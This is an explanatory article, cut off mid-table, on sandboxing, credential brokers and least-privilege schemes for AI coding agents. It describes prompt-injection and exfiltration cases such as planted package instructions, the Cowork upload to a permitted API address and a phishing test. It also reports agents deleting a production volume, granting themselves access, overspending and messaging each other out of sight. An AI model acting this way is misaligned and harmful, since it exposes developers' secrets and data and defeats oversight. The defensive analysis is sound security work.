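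Agents also often need the network to download packages. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's cloud version allows network access during setup to install them, then takes the agent offline unless the user enables access. This wouldn't help an agent that needs another package halfway through the job.

Claude Code's proxy relies on the hostname a program gives to enforce its list of permitted addresses, and it doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default. Anthropic warns that malicious code could use this to reach addresses that aren't on the list.

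### The login tests with one limit missing

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. The login example shows why, since the agent could follow text planted in a package that tells it to steal the developer's keys.

**With file limits but no network limits**, the agent's commands can't change anything outside the project folder, but the agent can still read the production password in the project's .env file and send it to any address. If the sandbox restricts writing but not reading, the agent can also send the SSH keys in the home folder.

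**With network limits but no file limits**, the agent can't send the keys directly, but it can add a command to the file that configures every new terminal. The next time the developer opens a terminal, that command runs outside the sandbox with the developer's full network access and can send the keys.

With both limits in place, neither route works, provided that no permitted address can receive the data. A network limit would also have prevented the accident in which the agent emptied the production users table, if the production database's address wasn't on the permitted list. Neither limit would stop the attack with the forged signing key, because that attack needs only an edit inside the project folder.

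### Three designs at Anthropic

Willison often complains that sandbox products are poorly documented, but he praised Anthropic's May 2026 post about its own sandboxes as an exception. The post describes a different sandbox design for each of three products.

When Claude runs code in the chat service claude.ai, the code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and its files last only for the session. The code can't reach the user's computer. This design mainly protects Anthropic's systems and isolates users from one another, but it also prevents Claude from working on the user's own folders.

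Claude Code works directly on the developer's machine, so Anthropic chose to restrict processes with Seatbelt and Bubblewrap. This sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use because commands inside it can run without approval. The harness runs outside the sandbox and determines whether each command needs it. A persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's approval can therefore cause a command to run outside the sandbox.

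Claude Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge a shell command. It uses a VM that can access only the folders the user selects. Users can connect a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. The last option would have kept the agent in the incident Docker described from deleting the family photos, but not from overwriting them.

At first, Cowork's whole agent ran inside the VM, and no program outside could grant exceptions. But whenever the VM failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside the VM, while the code the agent runs still executes inside it. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some of them need to reach programs on the user's machine. Those servers now run like any other installed software, so a company has to decide which ones it trusts.

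### The phishing test and the permitted address

In Anthropic's February phishing exercise, Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 tries. Every try used the same prompt, so the result shows that this attack worked reliably but not how often phishing would succeed in general.

Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would work in such a case, because the instruction came from the user and a model had nothing unusual to detect. Its post doesn't describe a specific change to Claude Code as a result. It does say that after staff shared the working prompt on Slack, which some internal agents read, they added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked the prompt up.

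By default, Claude Code's sandbox would stop only part of this attack. According to Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed commands can read credential files unless the user lists them as off limits. Sending the contents to a new address would need approval, but an employee who already believes the request is routine may well approve it.

An outside researcher reported the other failure, which happened in Cowork. Cowork has to reach Anthropic's API, so that address was on its permitted list. In the user's folder, the researcher placed a file containing hidden instructions and a key to a different Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy let the upload through because it was going to a permitted address.

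Anthropic fixed this by adding another proxy inside the VM that checks the credential as well as the address. It passes requests to the API only if they carry the token issued to that VM for that session. The check has to be inside the VM because the upload looked like any other customer's request when it reached Anthropic's servers. The check is probably weaker inside the VM than it would be outside, because an agent that took full control of the VM might be able to get around it.

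Anthropic now treats allowing an address as allowing everything the service there offers, including uploads to other people's accounts. It also reports that gVisor and the hypervisors have been reliable, but the parts it built around them have failed. Anthropic is describing its own products, but an independent test found a similar pattern. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) found that Codex's read-only sandbox allowed no lasting file changes in 83 test cases, but that some pre-approval rules could switch the sandbox off.

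### The defaults of Codex and Claude Code

The table compares the two agents on a developer's own machine. Claude Code's entries for reading, writing and the network apply once the user turns on its sandbox.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On | Off |
| Reading | Almost anywhere | Almost anywhere |
| Writing | The project folder and temporary folders | The project folder and a temporary folder |
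| Network | Off; commands that need it require approval | No address permitted at first; the harness asks about new ones |
| Windows, without a Linux layer | Has its own sandbox | Runs commands without one |

Codex has safer defaults than Claude Code, since a developer who never opens the settings still gets a sandbox. OpenAI requires its own staff to run Codex inside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands, while its file tools, MCP servers and hooks run outside it. If a component the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user changes a setting to make it refuse to start.

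Both sandboxes protect some files in the project folder that could be used to weaken the sandbox, such as the harness's settings. But by default, neither stops the agent from reading .env or the production keys elsewhere on the laptop. A sandbox also doesn't change what the harness sends to the model's provider, so the production password can still leave the company in the context window.

Other agents vary in how much they isolate the commands they run. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of source code from April, lists Gemini CLI, Aider and OpenCode as running commands with no isolation. By September, *Harness Engineering* (2026) described Gemini CLI as having sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows, though with less engineering behind them than Codex's.

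### What isolation can't do

A sandbox on the laptop doesn't change what a remote service accepts. If the agent holds a valid database password and can reach the database, it can do as much there as it could outside the sandbox. Alderson gives the example of a locked-down container with access only to a staging database. He often sees staging accounts with far more rights than they need, and with administrator rights an agent could run programs on the database server. The agent at PocketOS could likewise have deleted the production volume from inside a VM, if it could reach both the token and Railway. One remedy is to keep such tokens out of the sandbox.

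Data can also leak through a permitted service, as the Cowork leak and Guan's attacks through GitHub showed. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents used a shared package store, which they were permitted to access, to post messages to each other. The only complete protection is to block every outside address, which is practical for a login test with local data but not for an agent that opens pull requests.

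Work done inside a sandbox can cause harm outside it later. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) reports that Codex created harmful package settings without breaking any sandbox rule, because it was allowed to write in the folder where it put them. If the developer then runs the project in an ordinary terminal, the project runs unconfined. Someone still has to review the agent's changes before they leave the sandbox.

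A fleet needs boundaries between agents as well. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises separate environments for jobs that must not share data. Separate worktrees don't isolate agents in this way. Claude Code's sandbox lets an agent in a worktree write to the repository's shared git data, which it must do to commit, so the agent may be able to change or delete another agent's branch. Giving each agent a VM with its own copy of the repository would prevent that, but 35 VMs would take a lot of memory and disk space.

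Isolation can also hide an agent from the people who are meant to watch it. Companies often install security software that looks for suspicious programs on employees' computers. When Anthropic offered Cowork to businesses, the businesses' security teams found that this software detected the VM only as a single process and couldn't inspect what ran inside. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but says this isn't the same as live monitoring. To stop an agent during an attack, a security team would therefore need monitoring inside the VM or at the proxy.

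## Letting agents use secrets without holding them

PocketOS lost its production volume because the agent found a working token on the disk. If the agent couldn't have read that token, it would have had nothing to send to Railway. But many agents need to call services like Railway to do their work, so developers have built tools that let an agent use a secret without receiving its value.

When an agent can access a secret, someone may copy it and use it elsewhere (theft), the agent may use it for something nobody wanted (misuse), or the service's log may name the wrong person afterwards (misattribution). Hiding the secret from the agent mainly protects against theft. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes agents that held individual users' credentials but took requests from anyone authorised on the company's network. NVIDIA's testers could misuse the credentials through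 the agent, and often they could also collect them and use them elsewhere.

### How a credential broker handles a request

A credential broker is a separate service that uses a secret on the agent's behalf. For example, the agent fixing the login tests may need to read a bug report on the company's ticket board, which requires a key. The broker uses that key to get the report for the agent.

1. The agent sends an ordinary web request, but with a placeholder where the key belongs.
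2. The request goes to the broker, which identifies the agent, for example by its certificate or by the virtual machine the request came from.
3. The broker compares the address and the action with its rules for that agent. The rules might allow reading tickets but not deleting them.
4. If the rules allow the request, the broker replaces the placeholder with the real key. It does this in its own process, whose memory the agent can't read.
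5. The broker forwards the request to the ticket board and returns the answer to the agent.
6. It records which agent asked, what it asked for and whether the request went through.

If an injected instruction makes the agent send the placeholder to an attacker's server, the attacker gets nothing useful, as long as the broker adds each key only to requests for the service it belongs to. In November 2026, Willison described a sandbox tool that combines this kind of placeholder replacement with a list of permitted hosts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends keeping secrets from the agent in a similar way, but lists only limits on the network and on file writes as mandatory.

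The method works best for web services that accept a key as text in the request. The broker has to read the request to insert the key, so the agent's tools must accept the broker's certificate in place of the service's. Many databases instead require the client to use the password to compute an answer to a challenge, so the broker has to handle the database's login procedure. The production database password, probably the most dangerous secret on the developer's laptop, is therefore harder to protect this way than the ticket board's key.

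Identifying the agent can also be difficult on a laptop. According to Bitwarden's developer documentation, the password manager's SSH key service gets the requesting program's process ID from the operating system and uses it to look up the program's name. That name may belong to a short-lived helper program that the user doesn't recognise. If five agents all run git, the name also doesn't identify which agent made the request.

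In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, lists ways that brokers go wrong. A broker that adds a credential to any request becomes a confused deputy. If it uses the same credential for every agent, they all look identical in the logs. A vault on the same host as the agent only moves the secret. Thakker says a broker "concentrates" an agent's authority rather than removing it, so the broker needs strict permissions of its own.

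Vendors' descriptions of such products need checking against what the products cover. Hypr says its AgentPass gateway keeps companies' credentials and gives agents short-lived tokens for individual tools. According to Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*, the gateway can route and block coding agents' traffic on macOS, but on Windows 11 it focuses on reporting what they do.

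### Secrets for one command, and tokens that expire

A simpler method keeps the secret in a vault until a command needs it. *Making 1Password accessible to coding agents* describes a tool that uses a project file to list which secrets a job needs and why. In its example, the agent asks to run Terraform, a program that sets up cloud services, with access to a Cloudflare account. Once the developer approves that command, the tool copies the account's token from the password manager 1Password into the command's environment.

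The agent's command contains only the name of a profile, so the token doesn't have to enter the context window. A saved "don't ask again" rule wouldn't record it either. But the running command has the real token, and so does any program it starts. The agent may be able to edit the project files that control Terraform, so an injected instruction could still cause it to leak the token. The example profile's ten-minute limit doesn't apply to the Cloudflare token itself, so a copied token would keep working afterward.

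An issuing service can give the agent a short-lived token that expires within minutes, and the agent requests another when it needs one. A copy left in a transcript or a public repository has probably expired by the time anyone finds it. Thakker warns that a refresh token, which can obtain new tokens, is a long-lived secret if the agent can reach it. He also advises tying each token to the machine that requested it, so that a copy won't work on another.

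Token expiry does little to prevent misuse. The agent at PocketOS deleted the volume with a single request, so a ten-minute token would have lasted long enough. The token's scope matters more. Keycard's *Govern a coding agent*, for example, describes issuing a read-only database user in place of the developer's own role. Keycard sells this service, but it acknowledges that the pattern is a guardrail on a machine the developer administers.

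Other credentials on the agent's machine remain a problem. *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials* (2026) describes how its author, a developer, gave an OpenClaw agent on a small separate computer only a token for one repository and turned off the forwarding of his SSH keys. The token didn't protect him as he had expected, because he also connected to that computer with the code editor VS Code.

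### Using a key without being able to copy it

SSH provides good evidence that people can do harm with a key they can't copy. For decades, developers have been able to sign their logins through a helper program called an SSH agent, which is unrelated to coding agents. A developer can forward access to this helper, so that programs on a remote machine can request signatures without holding the key. OpenSSH's *SSH agent restriction* explains that an attacker who controls the remote machine then has full use of the developer's keys, and typically uses them to log in to other hosts. OpenSSH calls the helper a frequently exploited target.

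Requiring approval for each use makes a secret harder to misuse. *remote commit signing* (2026) recommends Secretive, a program that creates keys inside the Secure Enclave, a security chip in Apple's computers. Nobody can export the keys, and the user must approve each signature with Touch ID or an Apple Watch. The author concludes that malware can at worst trigger an unexpected prompt. That is true only if the user refuses the prompt, and someone running many agents may struggle to tell which prompts are unexpected.

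A developer who blogs as antonio (2026) describes his tool, lend, in *Running coding agents without handing them my credentials*. He runs several agents on disposable virtual machines and keeps his SSH keys, password vault and logged-in command-line tools on his laptop. When an agent needs information from GitHub, it sends the whole command to the laptop with a reason. A dialog shows the program, every argument and the folder it will run in. If he approves with Touch ID, the command runs on the laptop under his login, and only the output goes back to the agent.

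The laptop refuses everything its policy doesn't list. His own policy allows GitHub's command-line tool and one SSH key, and requires Touch ID for each use. The dialog marks the agent's reason and self-description as unverified because they come from the virtual machine, and neither can change what the policy allows.

This keeps the GitHub token off the virtual machine unless he approves the wrong request. His policy permits every subcommand of GitHub's tool, including one that prints the stored token, so approving that one by mistake would send the token to the agent. A rule in lend could prevent this by permitting only certain subcommands, such as viewing a pull request. He could just as easily approve a command that deletes a repository by mistake, and the agent wouldn't need to have the token for that.

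Requiring approval also slows the agents down. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, writes that human review improves safety but limits autonomy, which standing credentials preserve at greater risk. Microsoft addressed this tradeoff in its Azure SRE Agent by putting the controls in the software around the model.

### Jake Gold's case for trusting the agent

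In *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*, Gold (2026) argues for much broader access. Gold, an infrastructure engineer, lets his agents use his SSH private keys, a Gmail password and the logins for his AI services. He keeps the secrets in a vault, and commands usually fetch them by name without adding the values to the model's context. The agents can still read the values directly if they need to. He acknowledges that his setup meets all the conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta.

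With this access, the agents can investigate an outage, deploy a fix and check that it worked much faster than if he did each step himself. He compares giving them this access to giving production access to an inexperienced colleague, who might also fall for a phishing attack. He uses only Claude and Codex with recent models, which he considers hard to trick, and only on code he trusts. He says it would be a very bad idea to open an unknown GitHub project with this much access.

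Gold considers it silly to treat hiding credentials as if that removed the biggest risk. An agent that never sees his SSH key can still erase a production server if it has full administrator access through a proxy. He accepts that a proxy helps, because it can limit access, make access easier to revoke and keep a record.

Gold is right about this, and the history of SSH agents supports him. His argument for giving agents the access at all is weaker. Resistance to prompt injection doesn't prevent accidents like PocketOS's, in which nobody tricked the agent. He runs his agents in containers partly because they sometimes delete the wrong folder, but says he isn't relying on the containers to restrain a hijacked agent, which would still have access to production. He also overlooks scale when he compares an agent to a colleague. A new colleague usually has a separate account and makes one mistake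 at a time, while a fleet can repeat a mistake in many sessions at once. Gold builds AI infrastructure at Clor, whose vault he uses, so he has a commercial interest in the practice.

### How a service can tell who acted

If an agent uses the developer's GitHub token, GitHub logs the agent's actions under the developer's name. Helix's *your agent shouldnt be you* notes that giving ten agents someone's credentials creates ten copies of that person's access.

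A shared administrator account is no better. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an AI office assistant whose job was to file requests for access. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the agent tried to grant the access itself instead. With an administrator account, it could have succeeded, and the log would have shown an apparently legitimate grant without recording who had asked for it.

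One remedy is to give each agent a certificate. The platform that starts the agent creates a private key and a signed certificate that names the agent. When the agent connects to a service, it proves that it has the key, and the service can record the agent's name. *Sandboxing coding agents* similarly suggests using a separate author name and signing key for agents' git commits. These mark a commit as an agent's, but if all the agents share one key, the signature doesn't show which agent made it.

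A workload identity avoids storing a long-lived key with the agent. The cloud provider or build server that runs the job issues a signed statement identifying the job, and the service exchanges the statement for a short-lived token. Ganesan points out that these systems don't include a human approver and don't suit developers' laptops well.

A delegated token can name both the person and the agent. OAuth Token Exchange, an existing standard, records the person as the "subject" and the agent as the "actor". Thakker recommends carrying both identities whenever an agent does a task for one person, and allowing only what both may do. If an engineer may read and delete tickets, and the agent may read and label them, when acting for that engineer the agent can only read them. An agent that sorts tickets for the whole business would use its own identity alone, with permission to read the queue and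 change labels.

None of this works if agents can read one another's keys, as agents running under the same account on a laptop usually can. For this reason, Teleport, which sells access controls, makes sandboxing the first layer of its *Secure Agent Environment* and builds identity on top. Identity also doesn't explain why an agent acted. If a stranger's text misled the agent, the log will correctly name the agent and the user, even though neither did anything unusual.

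### Agyn's separate containers

Agyn is an open-source platform for running a company's agents, including Claude Code and Codex. It starts the agent in one container and each MCP server in another (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026). The containers can exchange messages, but they have separate files and processes. Agyn gives a secret only to the container that needs it, usually an MCP server's, and never to the agent's. If the agent asks the ticket board's MCP server to read a ticket, the server makes the request with its own key and returns the text.

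When an agent starts, Agyn also issues it a certificate that identifies it. Internal services receive that identity with every request, and access rules limit which services the agent can reach. If the agent is idle for five minutes, Agyn normally stops it and deletes its network identity, but keeps its saved work for the next session.

Benkovich and Valkov say this ensures that even a compromised model can't leak credentials or access unauthorised services. The design makes direct theft much harder, though a badly written MCP server could still return its key in an error message. The claim also doesn't cover misuse of authorised services. For example, a misled agent can delete rows from a database if the database's MCP server offers a tool for that. An outside service such as GitHub may record actions only under the MCP server's account. The evaluation compares Agyn's features with those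 of four other platforms, and only Agyn has every feature. It doesn't test any attacks. Both researchers work for Agyn's developer.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, a design from November 2026, tries to address theft, excessive access and attribution together. Ganesan identifies four classes of failure from five incidents.

| Failure | What goes wrong | The design's answer |
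|---|---|---|
| Ambient bearer secrets | Programs on the machine can read the secret, and it works from anywhere | Keys stay in secure hardware, with a separate key for each agent and service |
| Controls inside the agent | Text that misleads the agent can also disable its safeguards | A separate program checks each request before signing it |
| Scope that is too broad | The credential allows far more than the task needs, for far longer | A signed mandate lists the permitted services and actions and has an expiry date |
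| Missing attribution | The service can't distinguish the agent from the person | Each signature refers to a mandate that a named person approved |

The design borrows from passkeys, which replace passwords with a separate key for each website. A passkey resists phishing because the browser, not the user, determines which site is requesting the login. Similarly, the harness takes the service's address from the live connection, so a misled model can't choose it.

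Suppose the agent needs to push a branch. The service sends a random challenge. The authenticator checks that the mandate permits the action, then signs the challenge together with the address, the action and a counter that increases with each use. The service checks the signature and issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key. If the counter doesn't increase, someone may have cloned the key, so the service revokes it. If the mandate marks an action as high-risk, the developer also has to approve that exact action with a passkey, possibly on a phone. The authenticator signs a record of every request it allows or refuses.

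Ganesan judges that the design would have blocked three of the five incidents and contained the other two. In one of the three, the Nx attack, malware collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. He argues that with the Agent Authenticator, the malware would have found no credentials on the disk. But that would require moving every credential off the disk, and a single forgotten .env file could still hold a working password.

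In one incident he considers contained, a malicious issue led an agent to copy private repositories into a public pull request. A mandate limited to named repositories would reduce the damage, but an agent that needs both a private and a public repository could still copy content from the private one to the public one.

These are his own judgements about a system he hasn't fully built. He acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't prove which process requested a signature. The authenticator has to check this in software, and someone with administrator rights could defeat the check. The new signatures also work only with services that accept them. For other services, the authenticator can get an older kind of token through a broker.

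### What happens to the production database

Suppose the developer moves the production password from the laptop to a broker. The test database is unavailable, so the agent asks the broker to connect to production. If the broker's rules allow this, it logs in and forwards the agent's command to empty the users table. The agent never had the password, so nobody can steal it from the agent, but the customers' data is gone. If the broker had logged in with a read-only account, the database would have refused the command.

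The table applies the same test to each design.

| Design | Theft of the secret | Misuse of the service | Misattribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret supplied to one command | Possible while the command runs | Possible | Remains if the secret is the user's |
| Token that expires in minutes | A copy soon stops working | Possible within the token's scope | Solved only if the token names the agent |
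| Broker with one shared key | Stopped, unless a response reveals the key | Possible where the rules allow it | The broker can name the agent, but the service can't |
| lend | Stopped, unless an approved command prints the secret | Depends on the person who approves | GitHub records the user |
| Agyn | Largely stopped, because the key is in the MCP server's container | Possible through the MCP server's tools | Internal services can name the agent |
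| Agent Authenticator, if it works as designed | Stopped for keys in secure hardware | Possible within the mandate | The service can name the agent and the approver |

Stopping theft is still worthwhile, even though the database remains at risk. A thief can use a stolen password from anywhere it works, outside the developer's sandbox and logs, until someone replaces it. If an agent misuses its access through a broker, the owner can watch the misuse and cut it off. The owner can also block one faulty agent at the broker instead of revoking the developer's own GitHub token, since revoking it would stop the whole fleet.

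But the owner has to notice the harm in time, and the rules have to cover that kind of harm. Thakker describes agents on one engineer's account that spent roughly $500,000 on cloud infrastructure in about 36 hours. A broker that checked only whether the agents were allowed to create servers would have let each request through. It would also have needed a hard spending cap, which Benkovich and Valkov list among the features that Agyn still lacks.

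## Fitting permissions to the task

A credential broker enforces the rules its owner writes, so someone still has to decide what an agent may do for a given job. Any permission the agent holds but the job doesn't need is excess. For the failing login tests, the excess includes the production keys, the rest of the home folder and nearly every program on the laptop. Without these excess permissions, the agent could still break the login module but could do little other damage.

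If the developer cuts too many permissions, the agent lacks one it needs and gets stuck. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) calls granting too much "excessive agency" and granting too little "insufficient agency", and treats the two as one problem of balance.

### Why nobody knows the right permissions in advance

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example of how far an agent's permissions can exceed its task. A coding assistant connects to GitHub through an MCP server, using a classic access token with the "repo" scope. The token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, on every repository the user can access. Summarizing one repository's open issues requires only two of those tools, both read-only, and access to that repository alone. A newer, fine-grained token could grant just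 that. But the user's next request is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after may concern another repository. Someone who doesn't want to create a token for every request will probably go back to the classic one.

The permissions an agent needs can also change during a task. The login tests might fail because of a bug in the code, an outdated package or a changed database password. Each cause calls for a different permission, and the agent has to investigate before it knows which one it needs.

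A task may have more than one right set of permissions. For example, if an agent can find a correct setting either in a configuration file or on the framework's website, access to either one is enough, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) cites a formal argument from 2003 that the smallest sufficient set can't be computed in general, so a person or a model has to estimate it. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark in which frontier models withheld access that a task needed while granting access that it didn't.

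### Five levels of permission

A harness or service can narrow a permission at several levels.

| Level | Limit for the login repair | What the limit misses |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The harness doesn't offer a deployment tool | A tool it does offer may do too much |
| Calls | The agent can run the test command but not the package manager | A permitted command can take harmful arguments |
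| Arguments | The agent can write only in the login module's folder | The agent can write harmful code there |
| Returned data | A request for the test database's address returns that one line, not the whole .env file | The returned text can contain a planted instruction |
| Delegation | The subagent that runs the tests can't edit files | It can pass a planted instruction back to its parent |

AgenTRIM restricts which tools the agent sees at each step. Ordinary access tokens mostly restrict which calls it can make. Limits on returned data are easy to overlook, but one would have prevented the leak NordLayer described, in which an assistant that needed a single token read a whole file of passwords.

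### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose that an agent's permissions should expand when a task needs more and then return to a small baseline. The owner sets an envelope, which is the most the agent can get without a change of policy. The organisation's security staff set a ceiling, which forbids dangerous combinations of permissions whatever the task. The agent leases anything beyond the baseline for a limited time, and each minute of the lease uses up part of a budget that refills steadily.

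The price of everything the agent leases is:

cost per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Here w is the power of each permission. Reading counts as 1, writing as 3 and administering as 9. The factor h makes repeated requests more expensive. In the worked example, each earlier request adds up to 0.25 to it, and this addition halves every 30 minutes. The factor s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination:

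s = 1 / (1 − φ)

φ is the share of the combination that the session already has. The main forbidden combination resembles Willison's lethal trifecta: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something outside. With one of the three, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The issuer, the trusted service that grants the leases, refuses the third at any price. A session keeps these properties after a lease ends, because the model may still have the text in its context window.

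In the researchers' example, an agent that has read public issues starts to fix a build in a public repository. Read access is charged at 1.5 units a minute, and read and write access together at 12. The agent reads for six minutes to find the fault, adds write access for another six, and then gives up both. The total charge is 93 units, including a small surcharge for the repeated request. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have brought the charge to 240.

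Later, a planted instruction in a public issue tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent leases one private repository a minute. By the eighth, its leases use 49.3 units a minute, and the budget can't support a ninth. The issuer combines that request and the next 21 into one question to the owner. The owner sees that an agent summarising issues has asked for 22 private repositories. About ten minutes later the budget runs out, and the agent loses all eight leases. Before that, it had also tried to open a public pull request, but this was blocked because it exceeded the ceiling.

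The researchers chose this simulation's numbers to make the mechanism visible, so its results aren't evidence that the scheme works. In the simulation, the ceiling provided most of the protection. The agent had access to each of the eight repositories for at least 11 minutes, and copying code into a context window takes seconds. The budget limited how many repositories the agent could read, but only the ceiling stopped it from publishing them.

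The guarantees also hold only if the agent cannot act without going through the issuer. If a production password is still in .env, the agent can use it without a lease, and that use won't count against the budget.

A strict ceiling blocks legitimate work too. An agent that has read a stranger's issue and then private code can't open a public pull request, even if its owner wants to publish that code. The researchers suggest letting the owner approve one-time exceptions. Hegelich and colleagues tested a similar but cruder rule, which locks an agent down once it has read untrusted text. It refused 10 of the 12 harmless workflows that began with an issue. The sample is tiny, and they were comparing the rule with their own, more detailed system, but fleets like Dostal's do start from issues.

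### Whether a visible price changes what agents do

When the rules permit several tools, an agent can still choose a more powerful one than it needs. The elastic proposal therefore shows the agent how much privilege each tool carries. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of showing this information, without enforcing any limits, on eight models in October in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*

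The tests used 544 scenarios from ToolPrivBench, a benchmark introduced in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026). Each scenario has three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six can finish the job. For example, an agent can change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, but a second call works. Some agents saw a label on each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". Others were told to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after a failure.

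Each cell gives the percentage of scenarios in which the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones, and the percentage it completed without any powerful tool.

| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 / 18.8 | 19.1 / 21.5 | 9.9 / 39.5 | 2.9 / 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 / 3.9 | 5.7 / 5.7 | 5.0 / 18.8 | 0.9 / 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 50.9 | 2.4 / 52.4 | 1.5 / 68.9 | 0.0 / 65.8 |
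| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 / 11.9 | 1.1 / 14.7 | 0.7 / 30.0 | 0.9 / 20.0 |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. On Qwen3.5-397B, they halved the share of scenarios in which the agent jumped early to a powerful tool, but the share in which it used one at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%. In one scenario about publishing an article, the agent without labels tried one ordinary tool, met the error and switched to a powerful one. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before using the same powerful one. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked.

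The labels' content mattered, because a label of the same form that gave only a response time didn't help any model. Replacing 30% of the costs with random numbers preserved most of the effect in the two small models the researchers checked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a low completion rate because it was cautious. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors.

All eight models now have newer rivals, and three of the four researchers also proposed the elastic scheme. But the researchers conclude only that visible privilege is a lightweight complement to enforcement. The results support that, since even with both aids Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios.

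### CapScope: a separate list for each agent

CapScope, which Bouras and colleagues built for coding agents, enforces its limits in the harness. Each capability it stores pairs a kind of action (read, write or execute) with a test that the action's details must pass. For example, a write capability can require the file to be inside the source folder. The harness applies three rules.

1. **Mint.** Before the agent reads anything in the repository, a separate model call receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts what the whole task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction, turns it into a ceiling and freezes it.
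2. **Derive.** When the main agent starts a subagent, it proposes a list of permissions for it. The harness keeps those that fit within the ceiling and drops the rest.
3. **Invoke.** Before each tool call, the harness looks for a matching capability on that agent's own list. If it finds none, it refuses the call and tells the model why.

The harness splits a compound command and checks every part, so permission to run the tests doesn't cover another command joined to the test command. Jha and colleagues found that most defences for coding agents rely on a model's judgement. CapScope uses a model to draft the permissions, but not to decide whether a proposed call is malicious.

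The researchers compared it with weaker arrangements on the five repair tasks, running each arrangement 75 times.

| Arrangement | Repairs completed | Attacks carried out | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 72 | 47 | 145 seconds |
| One fixed policy for all tasks | 70 | 46 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 68 | 33 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 68 | 3 | 316 seconds |

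The fixed policy forbade familiar dangerous actions, such as reading .env or deleting folders. It made almost no difference because the planted actions looked like normal project work. The policy for each task did better, although it let all the agents edit source code.

CapScope's seven failed repairs had three causes. In two, the prediction left out permission to edit the source, which is clearly a wrongful refusal. In two others, the agent that ran the tests proposed the right edit, but the edit never reached an agent that could make it. In the remaining three, the tests passed but the session ran out of time.

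With CapScope, the mean time was more than double that with no restrictions, although the median was only 208 seconds. Part of the delay came from hijacked agents retrying the planted action, which they proposed in 34 runs and repeated in 27 of those. Every run contained a planted instruction, so the experiment doesn't measure how much CapScope slows an agent in a clean repository.

### PAuth: permissions from the wording of the request

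Many online services use OAuth permissions, which typically cover a type of action. A bank can allow an agent to transfer money, but the permission doesn't limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose PAuth, in which the user's request authorises the exact calls it implies.

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000.

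1. The user signs the request, and both banks receive it.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the request into a short program in a restricted language. It sees the request and the available tools, but no outside content.
3. Ordinary code extracts the part that determines each call the bank should expect. The researchers call this a slice. Chase's slice says that the amount must be Citi's balance divided by four, that the recipient must be Citi, and that the balance must be over $1,000.
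4. When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns $1,200 with a signature that ties the number to that query.
5. Chase checks the signature, calculates $300 and compares this with the agent's call. If the agent asks for $301, or names another recipient, Chase asks the user.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping. They also made 634 calls that departed from those tasks, for example by changing an amount. PAuth stopped all 634 and prompted the user about each one. When the researchers had written out every detail of the tasks, PAuth let all 100 through without prompting the user. With the original wording, it let 71 through and prompted the user about the other 29 because they were vague or referred to a file. The translation cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model.

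These are excellent results for precise requests. But the researchers assume that requests are unambiguous, and they didn't test software development. "Fix the failing login tests" doesn't specify which line to change, because the agent has to find it. PAuth treats anything a model has to work out as a value that no call can match, so nearly every edit would probably lead to a question. PAuth is better suited to the steps around the repair, such as closing a particular ticket once the tests pass.

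### Permission lists for the login repair

Bouras and colleagues illustrate CapScope with a failing login module. Their ceiling allows reading the project, editing its source folder, and running the tests and a type checker. The test subagent can only read the test folder and run the tests. In the table below, which adapts their example, the main agent makes the edits and an added subagent reads the web.

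| | Main agent | Test runner | Web reader |
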